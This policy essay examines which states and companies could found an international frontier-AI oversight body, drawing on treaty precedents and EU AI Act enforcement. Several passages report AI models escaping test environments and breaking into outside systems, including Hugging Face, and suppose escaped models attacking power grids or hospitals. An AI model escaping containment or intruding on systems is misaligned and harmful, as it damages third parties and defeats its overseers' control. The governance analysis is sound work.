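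A channel of this kind could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose an American company's model escapes during a test and breaks into a Chinese power company's network. Officials in Beijing might take this for a deliberate attack, but American officials could quickly call to explain what had happened and help them shut the model down. However, Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. Without such rules, a government embarrassed by an accident could keep quiet.

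The Shenzhen meeting on 19 November went somewhat further. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. This extends a November 2024 understanding between Joe Biden and Xi that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Chinese accounts were more general. Xinhua, the state news agency, reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

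The day after the meeting, Trump told reporters that "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". This was a change from September, and surprising from a president who had argued that regulation would help China win. However, WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) pointed out that he did not explain what the guardrails would contain, when the governments would negotiate them or how they would apply. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said the military agreement would not affect the competition between the two countries.

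By early December the two governments had a dialogue, a plan for an incident channel, an understanding about military operations and a promise of guardrails. They had not published a treaty that other states could join, and a private arrangement between two presidents is hard to expand.

The leading powers could instead negotiate among themselves and then open the agreement to others, as the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. They agreed in Moscow to ban most nuclear tests, signed the treaty on 5 August and opened it to all other states three days later. More than 100 signed within months. France and China, which were still developing their arsenals, refused. The treaty was unusually easy to check because the three governments could detect most forbidden tests from outside each other's territory. A hidden training run would be much harder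 to detect from abroad.

The main objection to starting with Washington and Beijing is that the whole plan then depends on both accepting. Suppose each has a 30% chance of accepting a serious inspection treaty and decides independently. The chance that both accept is 9%, about the same as the chance that 50 states all accept if each is 95% likely to. A very small group can therefore still be very hard to assemble, though these numbers are only illustrative. The two governments might also agree on rules that protect their own lead and do little for anyone else's safety.

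### Middle powers

The clearest middle-power initiative is *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched on 21 September. The Dutch government published it the next day. The call asks companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks. It asks governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN member states to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models reach certain levels of capability.

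Reports disagree about how many countries signed. The official launch list has 22 names. One is Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, and two are from Finland, whose president and prime minister both signed. That leaves 20 countries:

- **European Union members:** Denmark, Estonia, Finland, Germany, Ireland, Latvia, the Netherlands and Spain
- **Other countries in Europe and its neighbourhood:** Iceland, Moldova, Norway and Türkiye
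- **Elsewhere:** Australia, Bahrain, Canada, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates

The Finnish president's office gave the same total, 22 leaders from 20 countries, in *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026). The Straits Times' count of Singapore, the EU and 19 others, in *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*, also matches this total. Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries and the Commission in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. This figure most likely counts Finland twice, although another country could have signed overnight.

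On 28 October, leaders from 31 countries took part in an online meeting about the initiative, according to Calea Europeană's *Inteligența Artificială a devenit o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* (2026). Experts from interested states are due to discuss possible international mechanisms, as Cotidianul's *Inteligența Artificială, o prioritate de politică externă și de securitate* reported. The number of signatory states grew from 20 to 32 by late November, which is a small example of phased membership, although signing required almost nothing of these governments.

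Middle powers have a reason to act together. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, said when signing that the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards require international cooperation. A country without a frontier developer bears some of the danger but has very little say over it. Such countries also give up less by accepting strict rules on frontier training, which makes agreement easier.

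But the signatories have not offered to found anything. Their call is not binding, creates no agency and does not specify the capability thresholds, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted. It asks all UN members to explore an institution, which could lead back to a negotiation among more than 190 states. If the 32 wanted to go first, they would have to negotiate a treaty among themselves and invite the rest to join later. Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), but that agency had both superpowers as members from the beginning.

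Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, objected that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. He proposed instead enforcing existing European law and existing laws against hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions, according to cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*. This is a good objection to waiting for a treaty, but European prosecutors could bring cases while diplomats negotiated, and the evidence from those cases might help the negotiators.

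A lack of expertise may be a bigger problem for this group. Finland and Estonia, which both signed the call, have told their EU partners that Europe needs to be able to evaluate the most advanced models independently, according to Calea Europeană's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. Britain, which has a well-known testing institute, the AI Security Institute, was not an original signatory but is moving closer to the group. After a meeting of ministers on 12 November, Britain and Norway committed in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* to explore sharing best practices in testing and finding ways for their international initiatives to reinforce each other.

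### The G20, or the states with the most computing power

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. The United States and China both belong, as do India, Japan, South Korea and most of the largest European economies. In 2023 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American policy group, proposed a Forum on AI Risk and Resilience under the G20. The G20 is an attractive host because the leaders of both AI powers already meet there every year, so nobody has to persuade them to join a new group.

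Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to build a regulatory "coalition of the willing", and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, intends to outline the idea at the G20 meeting in Florida in December 2026, according to The National. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) reported that Burnham has also offered the expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute.

If Burnham uses the G20 summit to recruit whichever governments are interested, the result might be a middle-power group with a few large additions. But if the whole G20 has to agree, any member can block the plan under the group's consensus rule. In the toy model, 21 members that are each 95% likely to accept a draft have a 34% chance of reaching agreement, and Russia, China and the United States are surely less than 95% likely to accept inspections.

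The G20 also has no founding treaty or permanent staff, and its presidency changes every year. The host has a lot of influence over who takes part. Trump said in November 2025 that South Africa, a full member, would not receive an invitation to the 2026 summit. An oversight body could not work if the host could exclude a member under inspection, so the G20 would have to set up a separate organisation with its own rules.

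Governments could instead choose founders by how much AI computing power they host. The advantage is that membership would depend on a criterion rather than on political ties. A state that built enough data centres would qualify automatically, and the body would always include the states with the most to inspect.

The result depends heavily on where the founders set the threshold. If a state needed a tenth of the world's computing capacity, only the United States and China would qualify on 2025 figures. A lower threshold would admit more states, but it would also reward them for building data centres to get a vote. Where a data centre is located is also a poor guide to who controls its computing power, because a Chinese company can rent chips in a third country. Trump has said American companies will not be allowed to build data centres abroad. If the administration enforced that, it would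 weaken other countries' claims to membership without reducing their exposure to the risks.

### States together with companies

On 9 November 2026, six governments, those of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. All but France had signed the Finnish-Norwegian call at its launch. Four civil society groups also signed the Paris Call, as did ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and France's Mistral AI. These names come from the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). Libnanews counted seven companies on the day. The official list was open to additions, which may explain the difference.

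The signatories committed to a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. They agreed to publish non-sensitive evaluation results in a standard format and to create a public repository, which could include testing methods and stress-test results. They also committed to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise, with independent third-party evaluation.

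Companies can give examiners access to a model before its release, report an accident within hours, and explain how their systems work, which most governments cannot do. If OpenAI and Anthropic sign up directly, a body that the United States has not joined can still see some of the most capable American models. The International Labour Organization offers a precedent for giving private groups a formal role. Since 1919, each country's delegation to its annual conference has had two government delegates, one for employers and one for workers, and each delegate can vote separately.

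The danger of making companies founders is that they would help write the rules they are supposed to follow. A company with a vote could resist an expensive test, or support one that only its smaller rivals would struggle to pass. At the International Labour Organization, workers' delegates have as many votes as employers' delegates, but the Paris Call gives its civil society signatories no comparable power. Companies could have a right to speak and a duty to provide access, but only governments would vote.

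Second, a company's signature does not bind its home government. If the US government barred foreign testers from seeing an American model, the company would have to obey. Signing binds even the companies only loosely, since the French communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions, as Libnanews noted.

The official list of companies also has large gaps, with Google, Meta and every Chinese developer missing. Google is willing to attend less demanding events. The National reported that executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon went to Buckingham Palace on 4 December, where King Charles presented a set of principles for AI. Those principles are not meant to shape a future regulatory system, so attendance is weak evidence of who would accept inspections.

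### How much each group would cover

Four measures make the groups easier to compare. The first is the number of leading frontier developers headquartered in member states. The table counts eight: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in China. The list is debatable, but adding another American or Chinese company would not change the pattern.

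AI computing power is harder to measure because many owners keep their data centres' capacity secret. Konstantin Pilz and colleagues, in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), found that the United States had about 75% of the computing performance in their data and China about 15%, as of March 2025. All other countries together had about 10%, which is a rough upper limit on the share that a group without the United States and China could hold. The data covered only 10–20% of the world's total, and later construction, especially in the Gulf, may have changed the shares.

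The stages of the chip supply chain depend on each other, so a single percentage would be misleading. The United States leads in design. The Netherlands has the only company that makes the extreme ultraviolet machines used to print the finest circuits, and those machines need German optics. Taiwan manufactures most processors, and South Korea makes most of the specialised memory. A group that controls any one of these stages can slow production, at least until others learn to do the same work.

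The size of a state's consumer market matters because a company may accept rules to keep its customers there. The table uses shares of world output in 2025, calculated from International Monetary Fund estimates, as a rough substitute for market size. This measure exaggerates China's importance because Chinese households spend a smaller share of national income than American households, and because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their services in China.

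| Founding group | Frontier developers (of 8) | AI computing power | Chip supply chain | World output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine allies in Forethought's plan | 5 | 75–85% | Design, printing machines and memory | About 44% |
| United States and China | 8 | About 90% | Design and some memory | About 43% |
| The 20 original middle-power signatories | 0 | Under 10% | Printing machines | About 15% |
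| G20 | 8 | Over 90% | Everything except Taiwan's factories | About 85% |
| The six Paris Call states | 0 | Under 10% | Printing machines | About 7% |

The middle powers do worst on developers and computing power, and better on chips and customers. If von der Leyen's signature eventually brought in the whole European Union, their share of world output would rise from about 15% to about 25%. Adding the companies that signed the Paris Call would give its six states two of the eight developers and some of the world's largest data centres, through Microsoft. But that coverage would last only as long as the companies and their home governments allowed it.

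The G20 looks best on every measure in the table, but the measures cover only what lies within members' territory, not whether members would let anyone inspect it.

### What each group could do on its first day

| Founding group | Write standards | Test models | Verify compliance | Handle emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine allies | Yes | American models, if Washington agrees | In members' data centres | Among members |
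| United States and China | Only where both agree | Each tests its own | Probably not | Yes, through the incident channel |
| Middle powers | Yes | Downloadable models, and others by consent | In members' data centres | Among members |
| G20 | It could endorse existing ones | No | No | Leaders could meet |
| States with companies | Yes | Signatories' models | As far as companies and their governments allow | Companies could report incidents |

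Twenty middle powers could publish a good testing standard even if none of them had a frontier developer, and the G20 could later endorse it. A standard that the United States and China wrote together would have more influence, but might take much longer to agree on.

Middle powers could also start testing early, despite their lack of developers. Some companies, including most of the leading Chinese ones, release models that anyone can download and run. Examiners in Helsinki or Singapore could test those without permission if they had enough computing power and skilled staff. To test a closed model before its release, they would need the company's consent, which the Paris Call could help them get. Neither approach would give them access to models that a company keeps for internal use.

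An allied body that included the United States could start inspecting American data centres as soon as its inspectors had legal authority and training. That would cover most of the world's AI computing power but leave China uninspected. A slowdown that binds both leading powers would require the United States and China to accept inspection, even if neither founded the body. The body would also need Taiwan's cooperation to track chips from the factory to the data centre, whatever Taiwan's legal status.

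In an emergency, the most useful arrangement is the one between the United States and China, because they can call each other without a treaty or a vote. But a call between the two would not help Kenya or Norway if an escaped model attacked their hospitals. A body of middle powers could fill that gap by passing warnings among its members and asking for a link to the American-Chinese channel.

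## Whether a body without the leading AI powers can be credible

Twenty middle powers could found an oversight body without hosting a single leading frontier developer. Such a body would face three tests of credibility, and it could do well on one and badly on another:

- Its findings are technically sound.
- Its rules bind the states that wrote them.
- Its decisions change what AI developers do.

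The founders can do a lot about soundness and self-restraint on their own. Changing developers' behaviour is much harder, because it depends on companies and governments that never agreed to the rules.

### Findings that other experts would trust

A testing team needs people who can make a model do what its developer tried to prevent, and many of those people work for developers. *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) addresses a similar problem for a panel that would assess the science of AI. It calls for an open nomination process and a central committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government. Current employees and well-paid consultants would be barred, but former employees would be allowed. A testing body could use the same rule and also bar staff from testing a former employer's models for the first two years.

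The body can also prove its skill before it has any authority. Suppose a university plants a hidden dangerous ability in each of 20 models and the body's examiners find all 20. An outsider could then be 95% confident that the examiners would catch at least 86% of hidden abilities of that kind, since 0.86 to the power 20 is about 0.05. Abilities that arise naturally may be harder to find than planted ones, but few governments could currently offer this much evidence about their own testers.

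Publishing the methods would let others repeat the work. Morse and colleagues proposed that working groups release preliminary drafts and that the main report include every credible position on a disputed question. Governments could add dissenting footnotes, but they would need a two-thirds majority to change the experts' wording. A testing body can't publish everything, because developers could train their models on the test questions and criminals could copy a successful attack. It could explain how it built and scored a test, and share the full set of questions only with a second institute, which would check the result.

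The value of a finding also depends on how much access examiners have to the model. They can remove the safeguards from a downloadable model and test what it can do without them. If they can use a closed model only as a customer does, the safeguards may hide an ability that someone who stole the model could use. The body should publish the level of access with every result, so that nobody mistakes a pass based on customer access for a full examination.

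Morse and colleagues warned that leaving the leading AI countries off their panel's governing council would seriously damage the panel's credibility and legitimacy. Their absence would probably make governments less willing to accept the findings, but it would have less effect on whether the findings are correct. Officials in Washington could easily dismiss a report that no American had reviewed, but dismissing it would be harder if American researchers could run the same test and get the same answer.

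### Rules that cost the founders something

Countries like Norway would give up almost nothing by banning reckless frontier training, so a body made up of them would seem to be writing rules for others. To show that they are serious, the founders would have to accept duties that are inconvenient at home. They could refuse to buy models that fail the body's tests, even for their armed forces. They could also open the data centres on their territory to inspection, including those that foreign companies rent, and report AI accidents in their own hospitals and ministries.

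The body would review its founders first, starting with the one that hosts the most computing power. A founder should have the right to reply to a critical review but not to block its publication.

Secure funding matters here too, because a founder that pays most of the budget can threaten to stop paying when a review goes against it. Landmine clearance shows the danger of relying on a few donors. Five supplied 62% of the money, and an American freeze on foreign aid disrupted programmes around the world, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). An AI body could ask members to pay several years in advance and cap each member's share of the budget.

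None of this guarantees influence over states that stay outside. Three treaties that began without the most powerful states concerned give some idea of what to expect. About 120 countries supported each treaty at the start, so they are evidence about the effects of missing powers, not of small membership.

### The Mine Ban Treaty

In December 1997, 122 countries signed a treaty banning antipersonnel mines, according to the International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025). It took effect on 1 March 1999, after 40 states had ratified it. Members may not use, make, stockpile or transfer the mines, and they must clear mined land. The United States, Russia, China, India and Israel are among the 35 states that remain outside the treaty, according to Boursorama's *Menaces sur le traité d'interdiction des mines antipersonnel*.

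The effect on members has been large. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reported that 94 countries had finished destroying their stockpiles, which held more than 55 million mines, and that 32 had cleared all known minefields. Of the 162 current members, 157 say they have no stockpile. Greece and Ukraine still have stockpiles, more than 16 years after their deadlines for destroying them.

The landmine ban treaty's effect on non-members is harder to establish. Fifteen of them make antipersonnel mines or keep the option open, but only five appear to be producing or developing them. The other ten may be responding to the stigma that the treaty created, or may already have enough mines. The treaty can't have caused American restraint on exports, which began in 1992, before the treaty existed. The United States sent mines to Ukraine in late 2024, and in 2025 the Trump administration reversed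 earlier limits on their use, according to Common Dreams' *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*.

Mines and other leftover explosives killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, the most since 2020. About half of these casualties were in Myanmar and Syria, which have never joined the Mine Ban Treaty.

No state withdrew from the treaty until 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2025) recorded that Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that June, Finland in July and Poland in August. Each left six months later. All five were worried about Russia, which has used mines extensively in Ukraine. Poland now intends to acquire almost 15 million mines, more than a quarter as many as all members combined have destroyed, and Finland plans to produce one million from 2028. Ukraine could not leave because a withdrawal does not take effect while the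 state is at war. It announced a "suspension", which the treaty does not allow, and has continued to make and use mines.

Finland also helped launch the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI. It kept its commitment on mines until a hostile neighbour that had never accepted the mine ban became a serious threat. A state that helped found an AI oversight body and restrained its own developers, or its own army's use of AI, could face similar pressure.

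### The International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes, crimes against humanity and aggression. Governments adopted its founding treaty, the Rome Statute, in July 1998 by 120 votes to 7, with 21 abstentions. The United States, China and Israel voted against it. The statute took effect in July 2002, after 60 states had ratified it. The court now has 125 members. Bill Clinton signed the statute for the United States in 2000, but George W. Bush renounced the signature. Russia and India are also not members.

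The court can still prosecute nationals of non-member states. It has jurisdiction over crimes committed by members' nationals anywhere and by anyone on a member's territory, according to Reuters' *International Criminal Court meets under cloud of US sanctions* (2026). This allowed it to issue warrants for Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, and Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu.

Neither man is in custody. The court has no police force, and 34 people it wants are still at large, according to TRT Haber's *UCM Savcılığı*, which summarised the prosecutors' annual report. The record on members is better. The trial of Rodrigo Duterte, a former president of the Philippines, opened on 30 November 2026. Duterte had taken the country out of the court in 2019, but leaving does not cancel jurisdiction over earlier crimes, and a later government handed him over.

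Afghanistan shows the difference between members and non-members most clearly. Australia and Britain, both members, are examining alleged crimes by their own special forces there, and the prosecutors have helped them. The prosecutors' report does not mention the allegations against American forces. It is much harder to know how many atrocities the court has deterred, because nobody can count the crimes that leaders decided against committing.

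The United States has been far more hostile to the court than it ever was to the mine ban. In July 2026 it began a campaign to persuade members to leave and stop paying, as Africanews' *'Threat to US sovereignty': Washington launches campaign to dismantle ICC* (2026) reported. It had already sanctioned individual judges and prosecutors, and on 9 October it sanctioned the whole institution. A temporary American licence lets members pay contributions and the court pay salaries until 7 April 2027, according to Libnanews' *CPI*.

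Some members of the International Criminal Court have yielded to American pressure. An American official telephoned Chad's government on 23 July and asked it to reconsider its membership, and Chad announced its departure four days later, according to the Associated Press' *As Trump squeezes the International Criminal Court, more countries are leaving*. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, whose military rulers accuse the court of neocolonialism, will leave in June 2027, as Africanews' *Rights group urges African nation members to stand by the ICC* (2026) noted. In all, seven countries announced withdrawals within a year, the Associated Press' *Under sanctions from Washington, the International Criminal Court holds its annual meeting* reported. American pressure does not explain all of these withdrawals. But Ukraine joined in 2025, and Hungary's parliament reversed an earlier decision to leave.

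The ICC's remaining members disagree about what to offer Washington, which wants the court to prosecute only members' nationals. Diplomats have discussed protecting sitting heads of state from prosecution. Two thirds of the members would have to approve an amendment, which would then need ratification, and they could not vote before December 2027, according to Infokava's *ICC under US sanctions*. If the members concede this, states outside the court will have had more influence on it than it has had on them.

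The leaders of the United States, China and Russia also issued a joint declaration in November 2026 that the ICC and similar bodies should not "abuse their jurisdiction", according to Human Rights Watch's *ICC* (2026). Washington and Beijing disagree about a great deal, but both evidently object to international courts they don't control. An AI body that claimed authority over American and Chinese companies could also unite them in opposition.

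The court's practical difficulties are also a warning. ABC Color's *Los países afrontan en La Haya el dilema de salvar a la* (2026) reported that an internal review found 92% of the court's judicial processes depended directly or indirectly on companies with American links. Human Rights Watch's *US Sanctions on ICC Put Global Justice at Risk* (2026) warned that banks outside the United States may also refuse to deal with the court for fear of losing access to the American financial system. The court has since replaced Microsoft's products with open-source software and paid part of its staff's 2026 salaries early. Japan, its largest contributor, paid its annual share early. Members are considering whether the European Central Bank could handle the court's money.

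An AI testing body would be even more exposed if it rented its computing power from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. It would need its own machines on a member's territory and a bank willing to serve it under sanctions before publishing anything that angered a great power. The court began moving to other suppliers only when it was already under attack.

### The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons

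In July 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty that bans the development, testing, possession and use of nuclear weapons. The treaty took effect on 22 January 2021, after 50 ratifications. None of the nine states that have nuclear weapons, or are believed to have them, took part in the negotiations, and none has joined since.

All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the first conference to review the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which ended in New York on 4 December 2026. The treaty then had 75 members, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*, and another 26 states had signed but not ratified it. Growth has nearly stopped, as the total was already 73 in February 2025, according to the United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons to Hold Third*.

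The members had no nuclear weapons when they joined, so none has had to dismantle any. They gave up the option of acquiring them or hosting an ally's, but most had already renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. At the conference, they agreed on a UN-managed programme to match communities harmed by nuclear tests with offers of help, but put off creating a trust fund.

More than 12,000 warheads remain and the total is likely to grow, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic arsenals expired in February 2026. There is no sign that the treaty banning nuclear weapons prevented any of this, though it did not cause it either. Melissa Parke, who leads the main campaign for the ban treaty, argued that the conference had influenced nuclear powers, citing a new British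 inquiry into veterans of nuclear tests and a French law that widened compensation for victims. Even if the conference did lead to these measures, neither affects nuclear arsenals.

### Why similar beginnings led to different results

| | Mine Ban Treaty | International Criminal Court | Nuclear ban treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support at the start | 122 signatures | 120 votes | 122 votes |
| In force | 1999 | 2002 | 2021 |
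| Members in late 2026 | 162 | 125 | 75 |
| What the rules restrict | Weapons that many members had | Crimes by members' nationals or on members' territory | Weapons that only outsiders have |
| Main effect on members | Destroyed over 55 million mines | Trials and national investigations | Few new restrictions |
| Main effect on outsiders | Possibly less production | Warrants, mostly without arrests | No visible effect on arsenals |
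| Response of powerful outsiders | Mostly ignored it | Sanctions and pressure on members | Boycott |

The number of founding supporters was almost the same each time, so it explains none of these differences. The most important factor is whether outsiders hold the thing the treaty regulates. Mine Ban Treaty members had tens of millions of mines of their own, and each one they destroyed could no longer kill anyone, whatever Russia did, whereas the nuclear ban's members had nothing comparable to destroy.

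The court falls between the two. It has a legal claim over people from non-member states who are suspected of crimes on a member's territory, but their own governments usually control them. This partial reach is also why the court has suffered more retaliation than either of the weapons treaties, since great powers have less reason to retaliate against a body that can't affect them.

Mines are also cheap weapons of limited military value, so members gave up less than a nuclear power would by disarming. Mine clearance brought poor countries money and expertise. But Russia's neighbours left the treaty when they decided that mines were important to their survival after all.

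A group of middle powers looks uncomfortably like the nuclear ban's members, because it has almost no frontier AI developers of its own to restrain. Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) made a related point about military AI in *Network architecture for global AI policy*. They thought no broad consensus was possible unless the United States and China agreed first. They favoured a network of overlapping groups over one central body.

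This argument is convincing for weapons, which governments build for themselves. Commercial AI is different because its developers want foreign customers. OpenAI, for example, has to follow EU law if it wants to sell its models in the EU.

### The European Union's hold on American developers

Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, has allowed the European Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the EU and fine the companies that provide them. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Like a body of middle powers, the EU has no leading frontier developer on its territory, but it has a very large market and a law the Commission can enforce.

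It is beginning to use that law. In July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into systems at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had got into the systems of three organisations after a testing partner mistakenly gave it a real internet connection. The Commission sent each company two requests for information and received their replies on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages des agents*. The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, whether they had affected European companies and how each developer had changed its risk assessments.

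On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, or possibly in January. The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

Two Californian companies have had to account to officials in Brussels for accidents during internal tests. This is the best evidence so far that a government without a frontier developer of its own can make the leading developers answer to it. It doesn't yet show that the officials can change what the companies do, because the Commission has imposed no penalty, and any improvement in testing since the summer could be a response to embarrassment or to pressure in the United States.

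The power to restrict sales is probably a bigger threat than the fine. Suppose a company earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU. Losing that market for a year would cost it more than six times the maximum fine of 3% of revenue. The company would also lose customers to any rival that stayed.

A new treaty body would not have these powers, but it could work with governments that do. Its members could outlaw the sale of models that have not passed the body's tests. The body could also send its findings to the Commission, which would decide whether to act on them. The tests would then have legal consequences without the body needing enforcement staff.

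The American government might retaliate against this as well. Donald Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies, and Bloomberg noted that the investigations could raise tensions further. The EU is much harder to punish than the ICC, because cutting it off would hurt American exporters and banks. A small testing body would be an easier target. The EU has a "blocking statute" that can forbid European companies from complying with foreign sanctions, and the ICC has been asking the EU to use it to protect the court. If the EU doesn't do so for a court that all its members support, an AI body shouldn't count on that protection.

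### Models that never leave the laboratory

Market power gives states influence over the products developers sell, but a developer doesn't have to sell its most capable model. It can keep the model inside the company and use it to write code, run experiments and help build its successor. A ban on selling the model in Europe would not reduce any danger from this internal use.

European law may have a gap for AI models still in testing. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, some lawyers argue that the AI Act applies only to models already on the market. A Commission official replied that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. The companies may well challenge this interpretation in court.

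Even if the official's reply holds up, it covers only models that escape, so it does not address a model that stays inside and steadily helps its developer build something more dangerous. It also gives companies a reason to hide an escape, since the Commission learned of the summer's incidents after the companies disclosed them. A heavier penalty for concealment would help. If the penalty for hiding an incident were four times the penalty for reporting one, a company would gain from hiding it only if it thought the chance of discovery was below one in four.

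A broader reply is that the law covers how a developer manages risk as well as what it sells. Article 55 of the Act requires providers of the riskiest models to assess and reduce the risks of developing them, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. Bloomberg's sources said the summer's events could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research, despite the exemption for research. On this reading, the Commission could question a developer about a model it has never released. But the Commission would mostly rely on the company's own account, which is a much weaker check than sending an inspector to the laboratory.

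Lawmakers could go further and let a company sell any model in Europe only if independent examiners could also test the models it hasn't released. The American government could forbid its companies to agree, and a company might prefer to leave Europe. The threat of exclusion would work only while the developer valued its European customers more than its secrecy, and while Europe could manage without the product. Both conditions will probably become harder to meet as the models improve. A laboratory whose internal model does most of its research may care less about sales, and a country whose hospitals depend on a company's AI will hesitate to ban it.

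## When the body starts work and how it admits new members

Inspectors have no right to enter a laboratory or data centre until the treaty granting that right enters into force. During the negotiations, the founders decide what conditions must be met first. If they set a low threshold, the body may start without any members worth inspecting, and if they set a very high one, it may never start. They must also decide how other states will join later.

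### Counting ratifications

The simplest threshold for a treaty to take effect is a set number of ratifications, such as 40 for the Mine Ban Treaty or 60 for the International Criminal Court. No single government can delay such a treaty, because any other state's ratification counts equally.

A required number of ratifications can also put pressure on a hesitant government. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, needed 65 ratifications to take effect. Hungary supplied the 65th on 31 October 1996, which set the start for 29 April 1997, 180 days later. If the United States had not joined by then, it would have had no seat on the first executive council, and its chemical companies would have faced trade restrictions. The treaty had been before the US Senate for more than three years when the Senate approved it on 24 April, five days before the start.

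A small AI body might not have the same effect. If middle powers alone met the threshold, the United States might not mind missing the first meeting.

### Counting a share of the activity

Negotiators can avoid that outcome by requiring members to account for a share of whatever the treaty regulates, as the Montreal Protocol did. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997, which limited industrialised countries' greenhouse gas emissions, needed 55 parties to enter into force. These had to include industrialised countries responsible for at least 55% of that group's 1990 carbon dioxide emissions, according to the UN Treaty Collection's *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change*.

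The protocol had enough parties by May 2002 but did not reach the required share of emissions until November 2004. The United States had produced about 36% of the group's emissions, and George W. Bush withdrew American support in 2001. Russia had produced 17%, and all the other industrialised countries together could reach only about 47%. Russian ratification therefore became vital, as UN News' *Russia hands Annan ratification of Kyoto climate pact* noted, and the rule gave Russia a veto even though it named no country.

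In return for ratifying the Kyoto Protocol, Russia got the European Union's agreement on terms for joining the World Trade Organization (WTO). When the two sides agreed those terms in May 2004, Vladimir Putin said this would help the protocol's chances. Russia ratified the protocol that November, and it took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after governments had adopted it.

To take effect, the Paris Agreement of 2015 needed 55 parties with 55% of global emissions. By 21 September 2016, 60 countries had ratified it, but they accounted for only 47.5% of emissions, according to the United Nations (2016). The agreement passed the threshold on 5 October and took effect on 4 November, less than 11 months after its adoption, as UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement* records. Two reasons for this speed are that each country chooses its own target and that no country had a veto. China and the United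 States together had about 38% of emissions, so the agreement could have started without one of them. To start without both, it would have needed states with almost nine tenths of the remaining emissions.

These treaties apply the test only once. Canada left the Kyoto Protocol in 2012 and the United States has left the Paris Agreement twice, but both treaties stayed in force. If the founders of an AI body think a limit on training is safe only while it covers most of the world's computing power, they need a clause that suspends the limit when coverage falls too low.

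### Naming the states that must join

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has the strictest threshold for taking effect of any major treaty. It takes effect 180 days after all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it, according to the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to run it. These states took part in the final negotiations and had nuclear reactors. India objected to being on the list and blocked the text at the Conference on Disarmament, where every member has a veto. Supporters then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote in September 1996, according to Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty CTBT* (2026).

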